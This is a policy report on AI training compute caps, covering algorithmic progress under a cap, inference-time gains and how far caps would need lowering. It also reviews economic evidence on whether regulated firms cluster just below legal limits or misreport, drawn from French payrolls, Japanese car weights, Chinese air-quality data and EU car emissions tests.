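A developer that obeys a compute cap can still improve its models, because better methods and data produce more ability from the same amount of compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as the factor by which the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls each year. If every developer obeys the cap, how much it slows progress depends on how fast methods keep improving under it and how much ability developers can add after training.

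### Whether researchers could still find better methods

New methods come from experiments, and experiments need compute, so a cap might slow algorithmic progress as well as limit the size of models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute past discoveries took. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft treaty with the 10^24 limit.

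The study starts from two models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, whose makers published their training methods in detail. Barnett listed 36 innovations that these models or their direct predecessors used in pre-training, the main stage of training on a huge body of text. They range from the transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models, to ways of splitting one training run across thousands of chips. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations (FLOP) used to train every model in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. Where the paper gave enough detail, Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips. The models in the transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP to train, on one machine with eight chips.

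These two figures correspond to two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap, as Barnett uses the term, limits the total operations a researcher or company may use in a given period, say 10^21 a month. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips they may own or use, but not how long they run them. The difference matters because nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations. Most of the nine do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a whole model, though they may need many chips. One method of spreading training across chips used hardware as fast as about 480 H100s but a negligible number of operations, so a FLOP cap would have allowed the work but a cap of eight H100s would have blocked it.

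Barnett found that a FLOP cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. So would a hardware cap of eight H100s. Counting from Barnett's estimates gives the following picture for FLOP caps:

| Cap on total operations | Innovations that fit, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 10^20 | 14 |
| 10^21 | 18 |
| 10^22 | 24 |
| 10^23 | 29 |
| 10^24 | 36 |

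The most compute-intensive innovation used 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twenty-sixth of the 10^25 FLOP limit in press accounts of the superintelligence bill. Barnett adds up the compute for all the models in a paper, while the bill would limit each system separately, so researchers would have even more room. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and expects the same of US export limits on chips, under which DeepSeek built its model.

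The hardware result is less certain than the FLOP result. Barnett has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and nine of the 13 without figures are among the eleven that took more than 5 × 10^22 FLOP. An eight-H100 cap would therefore probably have blocked a larger share than the available figures suggest.

Both results have other limits. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and often the later work that showed a method still helped at large scale. The catalogue also omits whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google invented and kept to themselves, and it doesn't cover post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant or reasoner. These omissions could make research appear to need less compute than it does. But these researchers had little reason to save compute. Under a cap they could test ideas on smaller models, stop poor experiments early and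 look for methods that need less compute. The conclusion about 10^25 survives a good deal of error, since actual compute would have to be 26 times the published figure before even the most compute-intensive innovation reached the cap.

But that margin is shrinking. The computation used to develop each new method has grown about 2.5 times a year, and the hardware about 2.1 times, excluding innovations that used almost no compute. If this continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels may slow algorithmic progress. Those levels are 10 to 100 times below what developers used for frontier models in 2025. The draft treaty's limit is at this level, but it applies to single runs. On the same trend, the typical innovation would not reach 10^25 FLOP until 2030 or 2031.

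### How a fixed cap erodes

If training methods become g times more efficient each year, a model trained at the cap t years from now will be as capable as one trained today with cap × g^t operations. Estimates of g differ widely.

The most cited estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3× a year, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of pre-training in language models released between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also led by Ho, put many tests on one scale and arrived at about 6×. Ho's own best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is around 10× when post-training is included, with a plausible range of 2× to 50×. The highest figure comes from Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, whose *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) reports rates of 16× to 60×.

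| Yearly gain | Source | What 10^25 FLOP is worth after two years, at today's efficiency | Cap that would hold ability steady after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 10× | Ho, for Epoch AI | 10^27 | 10^23 |
| 60× | Scher, upper figure | 3.6 × 10^28 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The 60× figure needs some care, because Scher's overall estimate is 20× a year, with a range from 2× to 200×. For each of several scores on a standard index of AI ability, Scher found the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. A line through those models gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed for that score fell. The median rate was 16×, and a weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgment, was 57×. One score had a rate of about 30,000× a year, based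 on only seven months of models. The first of these was xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. Without that score, the weighted average is about 25×. After a critic objected to the inclusion of Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, Scher reran the analysis without those two models and got a weighted average of 44×, with the median still at 16×.

The estimates differ partly because of noise. The main 6× estimate depends on how ability rises with compute in just 12 of Meta's models, and the 3× estimate has an interval from 1.5× to 64×. The estimates also measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pre-training. Scher measures catch-up, which is how soon somebody can match an existing model with less compute. Catch-up includes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, whereas the main analysis in the *Rosetta Stone* paper excludes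 distilled models.

This difference is crucial if developers obey the cap. Ho points out for Epoch AI that distillation lets developers reproduce existing abilities with less compute, but doesn't give them abilities beyond those of the larger model. If everyone keeps to 10^25, there will be no new larger models to distill, although developers could still use those trained before the cap. The 3.6 × 10^28 in the table therefore isn't a forecast of what a capped developer could build, because no developer is known to have trained a model with that much compute, and there would be nothing at that level to copy.

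### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a second reason to doubt the high rates. Ho's 2024 study implied that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find those gains by experiment, removing one innovation at a time from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Together, the changes they tested made the model only 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. Even with published estimates added for innovations they couldn't test, the total gain was less than 100 times.

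They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9 times at one level of performance to 29 times at a better one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for training budgets in 2023, gives 352 times for the switch to transformers and 3,360 times for all the innovations together. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that total comes from two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

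If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from growing compute budgets, which made a few old inventions more valuable every year. A cap would then stop both that growth and the gains that come from it. They write that regulatory limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress, and that researchers confined to small runs could overlook methods that look ordinary until tried at scale.

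Measurements at fixed compute support the same conclusion. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined published training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using runs of at most 10^19 FLOP. Efficiency rose by only 1.57× a year, and better data contributed more than better model designs. Gundlach's 2026 follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at fixed data and model size at about 1.6× a year. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would achieve only as much after two years as 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP did at the start.

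But these experiments used far less compute than a cap of 10^25 would allow. Ho criticizes Gundlach and colleagues for extending their trend across about five orders of magnitude. Patel and Han say their own rate is low partly because small runs miss gains that depend on scale, and they didn't test post-training or synthetic data (text written by other models). A capped developer would still have more than 700 times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate the 352-fold gain. Any new design that worked especially well at large scale could keep delivering its benefits up to 10^25.

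The transformer's inventors used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, so none of the proposed caps would have prevented the discovery, but much of its advantage appeared only when developers had hundreds of times more compute. If a cap held the industry at 10^25 FLOP, a rate between 1.6× and Ho's 10× seems more plausible than 60×, though nobody has measured it.

### Ability added after training

A training cap does not limit inference, so developers can still improve a finished model's performance by letting it reason at length before it answers, by keeping the best of many attempts at a problem, or by building it into an agent that uses tools and checks its own work. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that the thresholds in the EU AI Act and Executive Order 14110 do not cover inference, and suggests that such methods might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26.

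That hundredfold saving is an illustration. The closest thing to a measurement is an estimate, cited by Epoch AI, that early reasoning models performed as well on science and mathematics tests as conventional models trained with roughly 10× more compute. Even a tenfold saving would let a developer at the 10^25 cap match, on those tests, a conventional model trained with 10^26.

The catch-up figures already include some of this gain, because Scher used recent models' scores at their highest reasoning effort but counted only their training compute. In one example, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. The newer model, also from Alibaba, cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens per answer. Adding a separate 10× for inference to Scher's rate would therefore count part of the gain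 twice.

Making up for less training with more inference takes increasing amounts of compute, because performance tends to rise by equal steps each time the number of tokens is multiplied by the same factor. If Meta's 405-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 tokens before answering, one answer takes about 8 × 10^16 operations, or 80 seconds on an H100 at peak speed. That is very little compute for a single hard problem, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software, but it is expensive for a product that answers billions of questions. A training cap therefore restrains mass-market products more than it restrains a few high-value tasks, including the cyberattacks and automated AI research that worry many supporters of caps.

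The law could narrow the gap a little by including post-training in the compute total. The total would then cover the compute used to teach a model to reason, but not the compute the model uses when it reasons. Synthetic data creates another gap, because developers usually count the operations used to train a new model but not those an older model used to write the training text.

### Lowering the cap, and buying time

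In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers a regime like the draft treaty and argues that governments would have to lower a fixed threshold once developers could train dangerous models beneath it. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At 3× a year, governments would have to lower a 10^25 cap to roughly the treaty's figure after two years to hold ability steady. At 60×, the cap would fall to 2.8 × 10^21 over the same period, low enough to have blocked 13 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's earlier catalogue, so a rule aimed at the largest models would by then restrict a good deal of ordinary research.

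Inspectors would also have to watch ever smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a training run that needs 10,000 H100s. If the compute needed falls 3× a year, about 1,000 would be enough two years later. By the same arithmetic, the run would fit on 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty leaves unregistered, after nearly six years. At 60× a year, it would fit after 19 months.

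Barnett expects compute limits to become useless if a single consumer graphics chip can eventually train a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* therefore says that to restrain AI for more than a few months, governments would probably also have to restrict some research, perhaps by tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work. This would be far more intrusive than a compute cap, and the need for it depends heavily on the rate of progress. The "few months" figure fits the fastest estimates of that rate, but if progress is 3× a year or less, a cap could stay useful for years.

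Supporters of caps can accept most of this, because they don't need a cap to last forever. Even an imperfect cap delays the point at which a dangerous model can be trained within it, and Barnett thinks the added safety is probably worth the lost speed. As a rough calculation, suppose a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and the largest run so far used 10^26. Without a cap, assume that the largest runs grow by 4.1× a year, the historical rate for notable models that Gundlach and colleagues cite. With a cap, every new run stays at 10^25 FLOP and only the methods improve. The cap then delays the dangerous model by more than eight years if methods improve by 1.6× a year, about 3.3 years at 3×, 22 months at 6×, and less than nine months at 60×.

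These delays assume that the cap stays in place and that inference adds nothing extra. Chips would keep accumulating, as in Gan's model of a mutual pause, so lifting the cap early could let developers jump to much larger runs and undo some of the delay.

The value of a delay also depends on what governments do with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring device for inspectors to fit to existing chips in less than two years. A delay of 3.3 years would leave time to install such devices widely, but a nine-month delay would probably end before they were ready. Barnett argues for starting such preparations now because nobody knows how to recognise when it will be too late for restraint.

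## Firms that cluster just below a legal limit

All of those delays assume that developers obey the cap. No general cap exists to study, so evidence on whether developers would obey one has to come from other fields, where many rules become stricter at a fixed number, such as 50 employees or a pollution index of 100. Firms, products or reports often pile up on the favourable side of that number, which economists call bunching. Bunching is good evidence that people responded to the rule, but weak evidence that they changed their conduct, because false reports can produce the same pattern.

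Most rules that economists study this way raise a tax or add duties above a threshold but don't forbid crossing it, so they are more like the EU's 10^25 threshold than a cap.

### Measuring the pile-up

To show that too many firms sit just below a limit, a researcher has to estimate how many would be there without it. Kleven and Waseem developed a method for this using Pakistani income tax records in *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012), and published it in 2013 as *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*.

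Suppose a country requires a permit for any generator of 100 kilowatts or more. A researcher counts the generators in narrow size bands, then sets aside the bands where the rule seems to have disturbed the counts, here those from 90 to 114 kilowatts. The researcher then fits a smooth curve to the remaining counts to predict what the excluded counts would have been without the rule.

| Size in kilowatts | Predicted without the rule | Observed | Difference |
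|---|---|---|---|
| 85–89 | 210 | 210 | 0 |
| 90–94 | 205 | 225 | +20 |
| 95–99 | 200 | 330 | +130 |
| 100–104 | 195 | 85 | −110 |
| 105–109 | 190 | 155 | −35 |
| 110–114 | 185 | 180 | −5 |
| 115–119 | 180 | 180 | 0 |

There are 150 more generators than predicted below the limit and 150 fewer above it. The two numbers match because every buyer who avoided the permit bought a smaller machine. If some had bought no generator at all, the shortfall above the limit would be larger than the excess below it.

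The excess of 150 generators can also be used to estimate how much capacity buyers would give up to avoid the permit. Near the limit, the curve predicts about 40 generators per kilowatt, so 150 is roughly the number it predicts in the first 3.75 kilowatts above it. On average, then, buyers were willing to give up about 3.75 kilowatts.

That figure assumes that everyone who would gain by moving did so. Kleven and Waseem allow for people who stay put because of inattention or the cost of changing:

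B ≈ h × (1 − a) × d

B is the excess, h is the predicted number per unit of size at the limit, a is the share of people who don't respond even though they would gain, and d is how much people would respond if nothing held them back. If a is 60% in the generator example, d is about 9.4 kilowatts.

Pakistan's income tax made it possible to estimate a, the share of people who don't respond to a threshold, because crossing a bracket line raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. Suppose the rate rises from 5% to 6% above 500,000 rupees. Someone who earns exactly 500,000 keeps 475,000, while someone who earns 502,000 keeps 471,880. Nobody gains by earning between 500,000 and about 505,300, so anyone in that range has failed to respond. Kleven and Waseem found that about 90% of wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed in such ranges hadn't responded. If nothing had kept people from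 responding, the pile-up below the line would have been ten times as large for wage earners and two to five times as large for the self-employed.

A small spike just below a limit, or no spike, is therefore poor evidence that people don't mind the rule. Large AI developers have lawyers to monitor legal limits, so they would probably respond more fully than Pakistani taxpayers did.

### French firms with 49 employees

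When a firm in France reaches 50 employees, it takes on new legal duties, including organising elections for a works council (a body that represents staff), setting up a health and safety committee and sharing profits with its workers. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these duties using tax returns from 1995 to 2007. The returns cover about 2.2 million firms a year, but the paper concentrates on some 200,000 manufacturers.

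In France, where firms take on extra legal duties at 50 employees, the number of firms drops sharply between 49 and 50 employees and stays low up to about 59. Garicano and colleagues compared this pattern with a power law, a curve on which the number of firms falls by a constant percentage for each 1% increase in size. They concluded that the duties cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. In their model, the duties lower French GDP by 3.4%, or by 1.3% if wages can fall freely, partly because productive firms stay small to avoid them.

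Two other patterns seemed to support the idea that firms really stop growing, but both depend on the number of staff that employers declared on their tax returns. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that number for two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47. Firms just below the limit were also unusually productive, as one would expect if able managers were holding their firms back. However, a firm with 53 workers that declared 49 every year would also seem to have stopped growing, and its output per worker would look 8% higher than it was.

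Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, tested this possibility with payroll records. French employers must file a record of every job, with its start and end dates, because workers' social security benefits depend on it, and errors can bring heavy fines. The spike at 49 employees disappeared when the researchers used these records to rebuild the figure that the tax form asks for, the average number of staff at the end of each quarter.

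Their comparison of tax returns with payroll records also shows how the spike arises. Tax returns are often inaccurate at any firm size, and only 10% to 20% of firms declare exactly the number of workers in the payroll records. But the share of firms that declare too few workers rises from about 50% to 70% around the 50-employee line. Understatements of exactly one worker jump at a true size of 50, understatements of two jump at 51, and so on, so that in each case the firm declares 49. In the fuller working paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022), Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu still found these jumps among firms more than 20 workers over the line.

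Errors in the payroll records are unlikely to have hidden a real spike that the tax returns show correctly. If they had, some firms that truly have 49 employees would appear in the payroll records with 48, and would seem to overstate their staff by one on their tax returns. The working paper looked for a jump in such apparent overstatements and found none.

Firms risk little by lying about their size on this form. The number of staff usually has no effect on the tax due, so a false number seldom brings a fine, and labour inspectors use a different definition of size. Understating the number can also help a firm avoid scrutiny, because the declared number is often the only public figure for its size, and a trade union looking for firms that ought to have a works council will start from it. The share of firms with a works council jumps from about 25% to 60% when the declared size reaches 50,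 but hardly changes when the true full-time-equivalent size does, even though the law uses the full-time-equivalent size. Profit-sharing follows the same pattern.

Firms that under-reported kept growing about as fast as similar firms that didn't, so the limit seems to have affected their paperwork and duties much more than their hiring.

Garicano and colleagues doubted that false reporting explained much, because lying to the tax authorities can bring heavy fines and even prison. They still saw a drop at 50 employees in payroll data, though a less clear one, and reported that their cost estimates held there too. Askenazy and colleagues built their own full-time-equivalent figures, partly because the ready-made figure in the payroll files leaves out almost a quarter of jobs. They see neither the spike nor the lasting drop in their rebuilt figures.

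The step-by-step understatement is hard to explain if firms are honestly staying small, so misreporting better explains the spike. The evidence is less clear on whether the duties also hold back larger firms. More than half of firms with around 70 full-time-equivalent workers had filed no works-council election report, so many firms well above the legal limit may not have been bearing the costs that the 3.4% figure assumes.

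The French state had accurate payroll data but didn't use them systematically to enforce the 50-employee rules. A regulator with good electricity or chip records could make the same mistake if it relied on the totals developers filed instead of those records.

### Japanese cars that gained weight

Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as cars get heavier, and manufacturers responded by changing the cars themselves. In a simplified version, cars under 1,200 kilograms might have to travel 17 kilometres on a litre of fuel, and cars at or above that weight only 15. A 1,190-kilogram car that manages 16 kilometres fails, but with ten kilograms of extra equipment it passes, although it then burns slightly more fuel. Cars should therefore cluster just above the weight threshold, where the target is easier.

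Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found such pile-ups and concluded that the rules had made cars heavier. According to *Working Papers*, a page from the energy-efficiency research group E2e, their data cover ten years and two changes in the rules. Such changes help identify the cause of a spike, which should move with the steps if the rules cause it but stay where it was if it comes from buyers' tastes.

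In a draft of the study, Ito and Sallee estimated that 10% of vehicles bunched at the weight steps. Heavier cars harm people other than their buyers, for instance by making crashes more dangerous for them. Ito and Sallee put this social cost of the added weight at $1,500 per affected car, or $700 million a year, which implies about 470,000 cars. These are draft figures and therefore rough.

Japan later offered an incentive for cars that beat the stepped target. A manufacturer could qualify by improving a car's fuel economy, adding weight, or doing both. Ito and Sallee studied this choice using data on how manufacturers redesigned individual models. A list of qualifying cars would not have shown how much each car had relied on better fuel economy or added weight.

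False reporting is unlikely to explain these spikes, since anyone can put a car on a scale. The weights were probably accurate, but the added weight worked against the rule's aim of saving fuel. Carmakers designed cars to fall into a different class, much as chipmakers have designed processors to sit just under export limits. Exact measurement doesn't prevent this, because firms design the product around what is measured.

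### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

China began publishing a daily air pollution index for major cities in 2000, and called any day with an index of 100 or less a "blue-sky day". According to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2013), a city needed blue-sky days for at least 80% of the year (292 days) to qualify for a national environmental award from 2003, and 85% (311 days) from 2007. A city still just short of that number in December could gain a good deal from an index of 100 instead of 102.

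Chen and colleagues found a significant break at the cut-off in official reports from 37 large cities. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) used daily pollution concentrations from 2001 to 2010 to test each city for a sudden change in the frequency of reports at the cut-off. About half of the cities had a suspicious break in their figures for PM10, airborne particles up to ten micrometres across. Suspicious reports tended to come on days when an outsider would have had the most trouble noticing them.

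Real reductions could cause some bunching, because a city can close factories or keep cars off the roads when the index approaches 100. But weather also affects pollution, so a city aiming for 99 would sometimes get 94 and sometimes 105. Its efforts ought to produce a broad hump below the cut-off, without a sharp break at it. The timing of the suspicious reports also fits manipulation better than last-minute factory closures. Manipulation is still an inference from the cities' own figures, and a monitor that the city didn't run would test it more directly.

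The share of false reports may still have been small. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, measured manipulation in 111 cities and estimated that 4% to 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year were manipulated. In a year with 250 reported blue-sky days, that would be 10 to 42 days, which could decide whether a city with a total near the award's requirement met it.

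### Telling the responses apart

The generator figures alone don't show what happened, and neither do those from the four developers who all reported 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The generator table would look the same if buyers had chosen smaller machines, if owners had reported 99 kilowatts for machines that produce 103, or if a manufacturer had sold 103-kilowatt machines with a software limit of 99 that owners could later remove.

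A test of actual output would expose the false forms, but a machine with its software limit switched on would pass. To find those machines, an inspector would have to examine the design or measure output again a year later. The choice of second source therefore has to depend on how firms are suspected of responding to the limit. French payroll records were good for finding false headcounts, but they wouldn't reveal a group that had split itself into two firms of 40 employees, each reporting its headcount accurately.

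A second data source can also help show how much of a spike reflects changed conduct and how much reflects changed reporting. Kleven and Waseem compared the income that Pakistani wage earners declared with the wages that third parties reported for them, which are much harder to falsify. About two-thirds of the bunching appeared to be a real change in earnings, and about a third a change in reporting. They also found that taxpayers relabelled income. Pakistan taxed people more lightly if less than half of their income came from self-employment, and an unusually large number of taxpayers had a self-employment share just under 50%.

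Researchers without a second data source sometimes use incentives to judge whether firms changed their conduct or only their reports. Waseem's thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, studies a Pakistani rule that taxed companies on turnover instead of profits when their reported profit rate fell below a threshold. Many companies bunched at that threshold. The rule gave them little reason to change their real business at that point, so the thesis attributes the bunching mainly to evasion. This reasoning would be less useful for a compute cap, which gives a developer strong reasons both to shrink a training run and to lie about its size.

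### What the method would need for AI

Bunching studies need many observations. The French and Pakistani studies had records for whole populations of firms or taxpayers, and ten years of daily reports from 111 cities amount to roughly 400,000 readings. A study of whether AI models cluster just below 10^25 FLOP would have far fewer. If the smooth curve predicted four models in the band below that threshold, chance alone would produce eight or more about one time in twenty. If it predicted 400, a doubling by chance would be practically impossible.

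The observations also have to be precise. In a simulation by Garicano and colleagues, raising the measurement error in firm size from roughly 15% to 50% made the drop at 50 employees almost impossible to see. Outsiders' estimates of training compute can easily be that uncertain. If an estimate is off by up to a factor of two, a run of 9 × 10^24 could appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. The developer's own filings would be more exact, but the developer controls them, whereas the French payroll records were both precise and hard to manipulate.

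Firms that don't know where a limit is will cluster in the wrong place. In France, the share of firms with a works council rises at 50 employees and again at 51, which suggests that some firms believed the duty to have one began at 51.

The method also assumes that the distribution would have been smooth without the rule. A 2008 reform in Pakistan provided a check on this by removing the jumps in wage earners' tax, after which the bunching at the old thresholds disappeared. But Pakistani taxpayers also tended to report round incomes, and Kleven and Waseem had to separate that habit from the effect of the tax. The smooth distribution would be harder to estimate for AI, because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. A compute range with almost no training runs one year could have many two years later, regardless of the law.

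Even with ideal data, bunching shows little about developers far from the limit. A developer that would have trained a model with 10^27 FLOP might stop just below a limit of 10^25 and join the spike there, but so few models are that large that its absence from the top of the distribution would be almost impossible to notice. A developer that lies about its compute can also avoid the spike by reporting 7 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 9.9 × 10^24.

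An outright cap would also make clustering harder to measure, because the usual method fits a curve to observations on both sides of the limit, and no developer would willingly report a run that the law forbids. Researchers would have to predict the missing runs using data from before the cap, when developers had different chips and methods.

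## Reported figures checked against independent measurement

Bunching studies assess reports by how they are distributed around a limit. Measurement of the same quantity by someone other than the regulated party tests the reports directly, at any distance from the limit, and shows how far they are from the actual figures. It usually doesn't show why they differ, because a lie, a faulty instrument and a badly designed test can all produce the same gap.

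### European cars in the laboratory and on the road

In 2009 the European Union adopted its first limits on carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from new cars. The limits apply to the average emissions of all the new cars a manufacturer sells, measured in a standard laboratory test. The EU-wide target for 2025 to 2029 is 93.6 grams per kilometre, adjusted slightly for each manufacturer, according to *Good on Paper*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer LeRaffl (2026). A manufacturer that misses its target pays €95 per gram over the target for every car it registered that year.

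A car's CO2 emissions on the road are fairly easy to check from a driver's fuel and mileage records, because burning a litre of petrol always releases about 2.3 kilograms of CO2. Researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit group, have long compared such records from the German website Spritmonitor.de with the official laboratory values. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that cars from 2001 emitted 4% more on the road than in the laboratory, and cars from 2016 about 37% more.

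A constant gap would have done little harm to the trend. If O is the official figure, R the road figure and g the gap,

R = O × (1 + g)

so as long as g stays the same, a 20% cut in O is also a 20% cut in R. But g was growing. Between 2009 and 2020 the official average fell by 26% and the road average by only 12%, which means that 1 + g rose by about 19%.

*Abatement strategies and the cost of environmental regulation* (Reynaert, 2021) used data from 1998 to 2011 to study how manufacturers had responded. Official ratings fell by 14%, against a target that Reynaert gives as 18%. Manufacturers could have lowered their averages by, for example, making cars smaller or selling more of their efficient models, but they mostly adopted new technology and gamed the tests. In Reynaert's economic model, the standard did more harm than good. Reynaert estimates that better enforcement would have required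 costlier technology and raised prices further, but that the extra CO2 savings would have made the policy worthwhile.

The EU began replacing the old laboratory test in 2017 with one that is longer and faster. For cars registered in 2018, the gap between official and road emissions was 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one. Since 2021, new cars have had to carry a meter that records fuel use and distance. The first results, from 617,194 cars, showed road emissions 23.7% above the official figure for petrol cars and 18.1% above it for diesel cars (European Commission, *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631*, 2024). That sample contained too many heavy cars from a few manufacturers. Díaz and colleagues used data on 7.8 million cars and found a gap of 18% for combustion cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023, including ordinary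 hybrids but not plug-in ones.

Carmakers install these meters and collect most of the readings, so the meters aren't strictly independent. Drivers' own logs on Spritmonitor are independent, and for the same years they show a smaller gap than the meters do, of 11% to 12%, so there is no sign that manufacturers have biased the meters in their own favor. However, Spritmonitor's users mostly drive private cars, and company cars tend to have larger gaps. According to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, ACEA, the carmakers' association, had complained in 2024 that the drivers' data were not fully representative and that only the on-board meters were an official source.

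Gaps also vary by make, from about 9% for Toyota to 26% for Renault and Fiat. A test equally unrealistic for every car couldn't produce that spread, so the cars or their drivers must differ too.

The standard did coincide with one large real change, a rise in sales of battery cars, which have no tailpipe emissions. Between 2018 and 2023 the official emissions average for new cars fell by 28%, and the road average by 15%. Battery cars account for almost all of the road improvement. Without them the official average fell by 16% and the road average by 1%. The same thing seems to have happened when the target tightened in 2025. The official average fell by 10 grams per kilometre in a year, to 96.7, which the European Environment Agency attributes mainly to battery cars' larger share of sales. Cheaper batteries and subsidies probably helped, but the timing suggests that the target did as well.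 The rule therefore seems to have made manufacturers sell more electric cars, while nearly all of the reported progress in combustion cars appeared only in laboratory tests.

Volkswagen's diesel fraud involved a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, and shows how a firm can defeat an accurate test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the company's diesel models on American roads with measuring equipment on board and found emissions up to 35 times the legal limit, though the same models passed in the laboratory. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in the cars detected test conditions and ran the full pollution controls only then. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the company later pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States. The Irish Times' *EU could be preparing tougher car emissions rules* (2024) describes the EU's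 new laboratory test as partly a reaction to the scandal.

### Plug-in hybrids

The widest gap in the European data arose without any need for fraud. A plug-in hybrid has a battery that its owner can charge from the mains, and an engine for when the battery is empty. The laboratory measures both modes, and the official rating then combines them using an assumed share of electric driving, called the utility factor:

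official CO2 = u × (CO2 in battery mode) + (1 − u) × (CO2 in engine mode)

In an example from LeRaffl, a car emits almost nothing in battery mode and 160 grams per kilometre in engine mode. Its rating is 40 grams per kilometre if u, the assumed share of driving done in battery mode, is 75%, and 120 grams if u is 25%. If a manufacturer sells a million cars and 100,000 of them are like this one, using the higher value of u lowers its fleet average by 8 grams per kilometre. The manufacturer then avoids €760 million in fines if it would otherwise have missed its target by at least that much.

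Owners charge plug-in hybrids much less often than the official emissions formula assumes. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265% more on the road than their ratings, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401% more, or about five times the official figure. The European Environment Agency (2026) published the latest data, which cover 2024, on 3 September. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, puts the 2024 ratio at six in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports averages of 145 grams on the road and 24 in the official figures. The road figure had risen by about 5% in a year, while the official one had fallen by about 15%.

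Plug-in hybrids registered from 2021 to 2023 emitted an average of 99 grams more CO2 per kilometre than their ratings imply. Europeans buy about 840,000 plug-in hybrids a year. If each lasts for 240,000 kilometres, one year's sales will emit about 20 million tonnes more CO2 than the ratings imply. The ICCT puts the total for 2021 to 2025 at around 100 million tonnes (newmobility.news, 2026).

This is closer to substitution than misreporting, because manufacturers applied the formula that the law gave them. A bigger battery raises the assumed share of electric driving, and so lowers the rating, even if the owner never plugs the car in. In the 2024 data, plug-in hybrids emitted 14% less than ordinary petrol and diesel cars, which is a small saving for a car rated at 24 grams.

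The EU has known about the problem for years and has corrected part of it. A less generous utility factor took effect in 2025, and a second reduction was due on 29 November 2026. Potter's *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* reports that, one day before that date, the Commission proposed keeping the 2025 factor until 2030. According to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids*, the delay would cover models with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, and the draft acknowledges a "significant difference" between road and official emissions. Germany's carmakers' association welcomed the proposal, but member states and the European Parliament can still object. After 2030, regular updates based on road data would replace the assumption.

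### Chinese power stations seen from space

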